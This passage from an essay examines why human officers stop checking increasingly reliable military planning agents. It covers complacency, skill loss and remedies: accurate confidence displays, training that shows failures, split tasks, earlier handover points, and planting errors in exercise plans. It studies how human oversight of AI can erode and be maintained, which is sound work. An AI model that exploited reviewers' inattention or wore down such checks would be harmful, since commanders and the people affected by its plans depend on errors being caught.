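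A more reliable agent takes that reason away. Suppose it takes an officer two minutes to check a plan, and she always recognises a bad one. If 30% of the plans are bad, she finds one for every seven minutes of checking. At 3% it takes her over an hour to find one, and at 0.1% it takes 33 hours. With a battle going on, she will sensibly spend the time on something else. (Reviewers in Ukraine have plenty to do besides checking.)

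A reviewing officer's inattention can cancel out an improvement in the agent's accuracy. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the officer catches nine errors in ten, three bad plans in 100 get through. The same number get through if the agent is wrong 3% of the time and the officer has stopped checking. Further improvement does help, since an unchecked agent with an error rate of 0.1% is better than either. But the remaining errors will probably cluster on the day the enemy tries something new, when the officer has had weeks of evidence that checking is pointless.

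A battle manager who always starts from the software's plan also gets little practice at making her own, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to check it. According to the meta-analysis, people improve on an AI mainly when they are better than it at the task, so as her skill fades, she becomes less able to improve on the agent's plans. The agent's fluency makes this worse, because its explanation sounds equally confident whether or not it accounted for the cloud.

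### Remedies and their measured effects

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people how confident the agent was made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. Confidence displays can still help in particular cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots in a simulator a program that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see its confidence change from moment to moment followed it more selectively and stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. The display is useful only if it is accurate, and confidence is least likely to be accurate when an enemy has built a decoy to produce a confident mistake.

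Training works better when it includes the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, taught people to run a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told it could. The experience reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. Together with the finding that explanations work better when people learn whether they were right, this suggests that soldiers should spend less time hearing about AI and more time catching its errors and seeing the results.

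Another remedy is to divide the work in advance, so that the agent does only the parts at which it is clearly better and hands over at agreed points. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. In those three, the team outperformed the better of the two working alone by an average g of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

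Handover points help only if the person has enough time to use them. A rule that made the Patriot crew wait and look again might have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. An easier option is to place the handover earlier. An officer can spend ten minutes deciding which kinds of missile Iraq has and entering tighter criteria, so that the system is less likely to be wrong when it has one minute to decide. The second shootdown also suggests an easy precaution, which is to keep "ready" and "fire" as separate settings.

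Finally, an army could plant errors in the plans that crews review during exercises. Airports keep screeners alert this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a planning agent is wrong once in 1,000 plans, and instructors add one bad plan in every 50, a crew will meet about 21 times as many errors as it otherwise would. The planted plans should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as the heat-seeking weapon under cloud, or crews will just learn to spot the plants. Nobody should do this with live weapons, because a planted plan that the crew misses could kill someone. In an exercise, planted errors give the crew practice and a reason to check each plan, and the army can measure what share of bad plans each crew catches.
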